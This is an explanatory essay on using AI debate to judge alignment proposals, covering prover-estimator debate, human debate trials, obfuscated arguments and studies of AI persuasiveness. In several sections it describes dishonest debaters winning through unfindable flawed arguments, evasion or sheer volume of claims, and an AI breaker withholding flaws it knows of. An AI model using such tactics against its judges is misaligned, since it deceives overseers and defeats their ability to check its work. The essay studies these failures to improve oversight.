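Every round ends with a judge deciding whether the counterexample holds. This is the hardest role to give to AI systems because no later step corrects a wrong verdict, whereas a good breaker catches a weak builder's mistakes and a good judge rejects flaws the breaker invents. If developers also train the builder and the breaker on the judge's verdicts, both will learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

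The danger is smallest when the counterexample is a formal proof. A program such as Lean checks each step against fixed rules of logic, so eloquence doesn't affect the result. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents rules under which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Its acknowledgements thank Lean for "refusing to buy" Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. The first preprint still had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of a key term. Three researchers who have since joined the paper found and fixed it.

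Even when a proof is correct, a person has to judge whether its assumptions hold in practice. Software could confirm that Friedl and colleagues' theorem about the human simulator follows from its definitions, but it couldn't decide whether real training is ever as indifferent between agents as the theorem assumes. When the counterexample is a failure story, software can't reject it by checking its steps, so a person has to make every judgment, including whether the imagined predictor is plausible and whether it knows that its answer is wrong.

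### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) comes closest to a worked-out design for this job. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The judge can settle a dispute without understanding all of it. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one system writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function gives the wrong result. The writer traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single step that relies on a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the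 live system runs.

Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with very little of it can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which is thought to include problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The question behind the builder–breaker game, whether some proposal is safe in every plausible world, has a suitable form because the builder can name a proposal, the breaker can name a world, and the judge only has to check that pair. But the proof assumes that the breaker always names a fatal world if there is one, and real breakers overlook things.

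*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two uses of oversight methods, both of which could apply to debate. Developers could train systems on debate verdicts so that honesty becomes the best policy, or use debate to catch a system giving a false answer. The second use is closer to the builder–breaker game and needs no new training.

### Trials with human debaters

Before serious debates between AI systems were possible, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these trials, which began in 2019. The debaters stood in for highly capable AI systems, and the judges knew less than they did. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers, and the team wanted rules that would prevent this.

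Most of the questions came from a book of physics puzzles. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level changes when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

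The researchers worked much as a builder and breaker do: they wrote rules, ran debates, looked for how the dishonest side won, and changed the rules. Free-form debate failed early, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. When asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, one dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a question of his own to take control of the conversation.

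In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed the problems they had met and the rule that answered each:

| What the dishonest debater could do | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Both sides state separate claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
| Make claims that are each true but misleading together | The debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
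| Speak vaguely and choose the meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement |
| Return to the same question forever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Exaggerate how certain a claim is | A score for accurate probabilities replaces winning and losing |
| Exploit claims that can't both be true | Each answer takes the earlier answers as given |

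A human debater can't be copied the way software can, so in the trials a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement answered in the debater's place.

Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater gives that figure, and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains 0.03 bits on the honest one each time the claim is true and loses 7.6 bits each time it is false, so the honest debater comes out ahead by about 0.12 bits on average.

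The first judges the team hired were often inattentive, so the team introduced a short test. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question *wrong*, so that the debate would be of some use to them.

### The obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stops a dishonest debater from using a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only answer that one of the steps must be wrong.

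Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater argues that it has prime factors smaller than itself, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can therefore only object that one of them must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the steps in the proof of the test.

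An AI system can defend any false claim F by picking a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claiming both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. A slightly more complicated version splits each of these claims again without adding another false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

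Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the RSA example probably wouldn't fool anyone. The honest debater might persuade the judge that the proof of the test is much easier to check than the factoring claim, so that finding no mistake in the proof is evidence that it is correct. They saw no similar solution in the physics debates, where an expert may distrust an argument only because its approach feels messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson. Honest arguments were also long. Two had reached about 20 to 30 steps with much still to write out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a step to favour the honest side.

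They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few. In the builder–breaker game, this would cause trouble at step 5, where the builder argues that the breaker's scenario is implausible. An AI builder could support that claim with a thousand-step argument. An AI breaker might be confident that the argument is wrong but unable to show where, and a judge who expects breakers to point to the faulty step would side with the builder.

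### The prover and the estimator

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates how probable each one is. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down further. If the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its earlier ones, the prover wins points from the estimator for having called the direction correctly, or loses points to it for having called it wrong. In the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains.

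Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four, three true and one false, and nobody knows which is false. The estimator gives each a probability of 75 per cent. If the prover says the probability of one claim is too low, and a person then judges that claim, the prover gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time. On average, the obfuscated argument earns the prover nothing. Under the old rules, an honest opponent would have had to guess the false claim at each split, and over five rounds of splitting into four would have guessed correctly every time in about one in 1,024 debates.

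If all four subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the prover gains 0.25 every time. The prover's reward depends on whether it knows more than the estimator accounted for.

The protocol works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, is unstable. A dishonest estimator could give each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct and the conclusion a zero per cent chance. These estimates would be consistent, since exactly one step might be wrong, and an honest prover could win only 0.01 by challenging the estimate for any one step.

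Now suppose that 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be flawed before they stopped being a majority. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance of this is at most 4 per cent, even if the flaws tend to occur together. The ratio between the two percentages is written ρ, so ρ is 4 for the drug studies and 100 for the proof. With d levels of subclaims, the main theorem guarantees that:

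honest prover's average reward ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

any prover's average reward ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

The first line holds for any estimator. The second holds for an estimator that uses enough computation to make the margin of error η as small as required. A prover that always answers wrongly can then earn almost nothing. But η must be small compared with the honest reward, which may be only 1/4,096 when ρ is 4, d is 5 and the largest payment in the last round is 1. Each extra subclaim also multiplies the estimator's computation by eight, so the prover can't list many at a time.

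The proof takes several other things for granted:

- A person could check a full argument for the true answer, whether that answer is yes or no, given enough time.
- The honest prover can answer every subclaim it raises.
- The person in the last round judges correctly.
- The two sides have similar abilities.

Stability matters only for the honest prover. If a true claim has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects it, which is the safer mistake. But Barnes's concern had been these fragile honest arguments. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she praised the technical work but didn't think it solved her original examples. She had always thought a judge could stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and had wanted a way to tell the honest ones apart. She acknowledged that her human debaters might have found more stable arguments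 if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Alignment proposals fit the protocol badly under the worst-case standard. The claim that a proposal is safe in every plausible world fails if it is wrong about even one, so it is as unstable as the 100-step proof. Demski's probabilistic version of the game would fit better, because a proposal with several independent arguments for its safety can survive a small doubt about each.

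### Experiments with model debaters

The theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but not that anyone can train one. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting probabilities that the prover can distinguish from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody can carry out the procedure.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to achieve this through ordinary training, using multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The prover and the estimator began as copies of the same small language model, which had 1 billion parameters in the main experiment. A larger model replaced the human judge.

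The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent without a clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed its behaviour. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate, the 3-billion-parameter prover broke a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it. The estimator had the passage, but its estimates stayed close to 50 per cent throughout.

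Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not a matter of scale. That is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and noisy judging. They also never tested an obfuscated argument. Their results show that weak models are hard to train with this protocol, but not how a 2026 frontier model would do.

Earlier tests of simpler debates were more encouraging, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in them. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes tests in which a judge must answer a question about a story they haven't read, and two debaters can show the judge verified quotations from it. For comparison, the judge sometimes hears from a single adviser, who has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Michael's group hired half of New York University's debate team for the version with people.

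Judging alignment proposals requires a stricter standard than beating a comparison like that. Barnes would rather ask whether debate gives the correct answer with very high reliability when the judges are well trained and engage deeply. Irving agreed with her about the gap, and thought that experiments since her trials had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments.

### Persuading the judge

A debater can also win by being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again.

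The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems beat them by a further 4.6 points. After 43 of the debaters were coached against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was 4.1 points.

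That gap disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the restriction. The total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People's impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

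These results are a reason to limit how much debaters can write. Barnes's trials capped each argument at 250 characters, roughly 40 words, to save the judge's time, and a cap may also help the judge reach the right verdict. But it only reduces the AI's persuasiveness to that of a coached champion, who can still change people's minds about what is true.

The persuaders in the study had no opponent to contradict them, so the figures may overstate the danger in a debate, but rebutting a false claim usually takes more words than making it. It might help a little if the judge waited before deciding. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. However, the human persuaders' effect faded to almost nothing over the same period, and good arguments may fade too.

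Judges may also want a proposal to succeed before anyone tries to persuade them. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, a reader asked what happens if people are systematically biased, for example if they always find pleasant claims more probable. Irving called this a big issue, noting that many organisations plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research and that people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

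### A breaker that holds back

If an AI breaker knows of a flaw and leaves it out, the judge can't weigh it, and the record looks the same as one from an honest search that found nothing. The earlier calculation of what a failed search is worth counts withheld flaws among the flaws that no breaker can see, and further searches by the same model wouldn't expose them.

Debate gives the breaker a reason to speak up, because it loses if it doesn't. But this assumes that the breaker is trying to win, and that training has taught it to look for flaws of this kind. The summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) names three other things developers would need before they could rely on the method: some guarantee that the system explores its options properly in training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Even then, part of the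 paper's argument holds only where the stakes are low, and they aren't low when choosing how to align a system more capable than people.

The two sides also have to know the same things. Irving thinks a prover can't hide much from an estimator of similar ability that can see its reasoning, but that a much stronger model could make arguments the weaker one can't defend against. Using two copies of one model closes the gap in knowledge, but it doesn't help if the model has an incentive to hide flaws, since both copies may share it. The judge then needs evidence from outside the debate, such as flaws that people found without the model's help or counterexamples from a breaker that other developers trained differently.

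### Is checking easier than finding?

Most hopes for a human judge depend on people being able to recognise good work they couldn't have produced. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras present this as a lesson from computer science in their slides, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." The mathematical counterexamples of 2026 fit this well, since an AI system could spend hours on a search whose result took minutes to check.

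John Wentworth denies that checking work is easier than producing it in general, and some simple cases support him. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Checking a complicated program from a stranger may also be much harder than writing a simple one with the same purpose.

In the builder–breaker game, checking a counterexample is probably easier than finding one, because a counterexample concerns a single world. It is much less obvious that checking a proposal is easier than devising one, because nobody knows a short way to check that a proposal is safe in every plausible world.

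In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) writes that much alignment work looks to him like normal science, and he is optimistic about evaluating it because humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science. He worries more about other forms of alignment research, which may be especially hard to evaluate. A commenter on the piece was more pessimistic, arguing that alignment can only be evaluated by human judgement that may be faulty. Research that makes AI more capable, by contrast, eventually affects something easy to measure, such as revenue, and people can recover from a failure and try again. The commenter thought no amount of effort would remove the risk that alignment is simply harder to automate.

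*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI-written work may be harder to judge than a colleague's because training optimises it more strongly for human approval. Even when every result is correct, judges who treat ten related pieces of evidence as independent will be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

Another position is that a person must understand the final step of the argument. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic hopes that whenever people rely on a system's answer, the argument for it will end in something a human fully understands, so that nobody defers much to the model. Work on clearer concepts would help such a judge, for the reasons MIRI gives for deconfusion research.

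The human simulator is a useful test for all of these positions because it was once a new idea. If a breaker raised it against ARC's baseline strategy, a judge who had never heard of it could probably confirm in a few minutes that such a reporter would match every label and still be wrong about a faked picture. The objection suits a debate because it is short and has no hidden parts, and checking it was easier than finding it.

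If no breaker raises the objection, the same judge sees only the baseline, which looks fine. Many of the optimistic researchers Christiano had talked to also thought it was fine, and they knew far more about training than an ordinary judge would. The judge wouldn't have felt they were deferring to anyone by approving the baseline, because the case for it is easy to understand. Bowman's condition would have helped only a judge who thought to ask what else could produce the same labels.

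Carlsmith's normal science would have had the same trouble at first. The baseline would have scored perfectly in an experiment on the easy scenes, whichever reporter training had found. Experimenters could plan a test for the human simulator only after somebody had described it, so the empirical work depended on a conceptual step that it couldn't have replaced. This supports Wentworth's side, at least for judging proposals.

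In 2020, Barnes and Christiano wrote that when nobody has the right answer, almost any incentive is likely to reward an answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors over the one the model believes is best. Debate is such an incentive too. An opponent's objections are meant to make the false answer sound implausible, but Barnes has pointed out that a model may know things for which it has no human-understandable argument. If a theft left no trace a person could follow, the honest debater would have nothing to show the judge, and the winning strategy would be to predict what the judge will believe.
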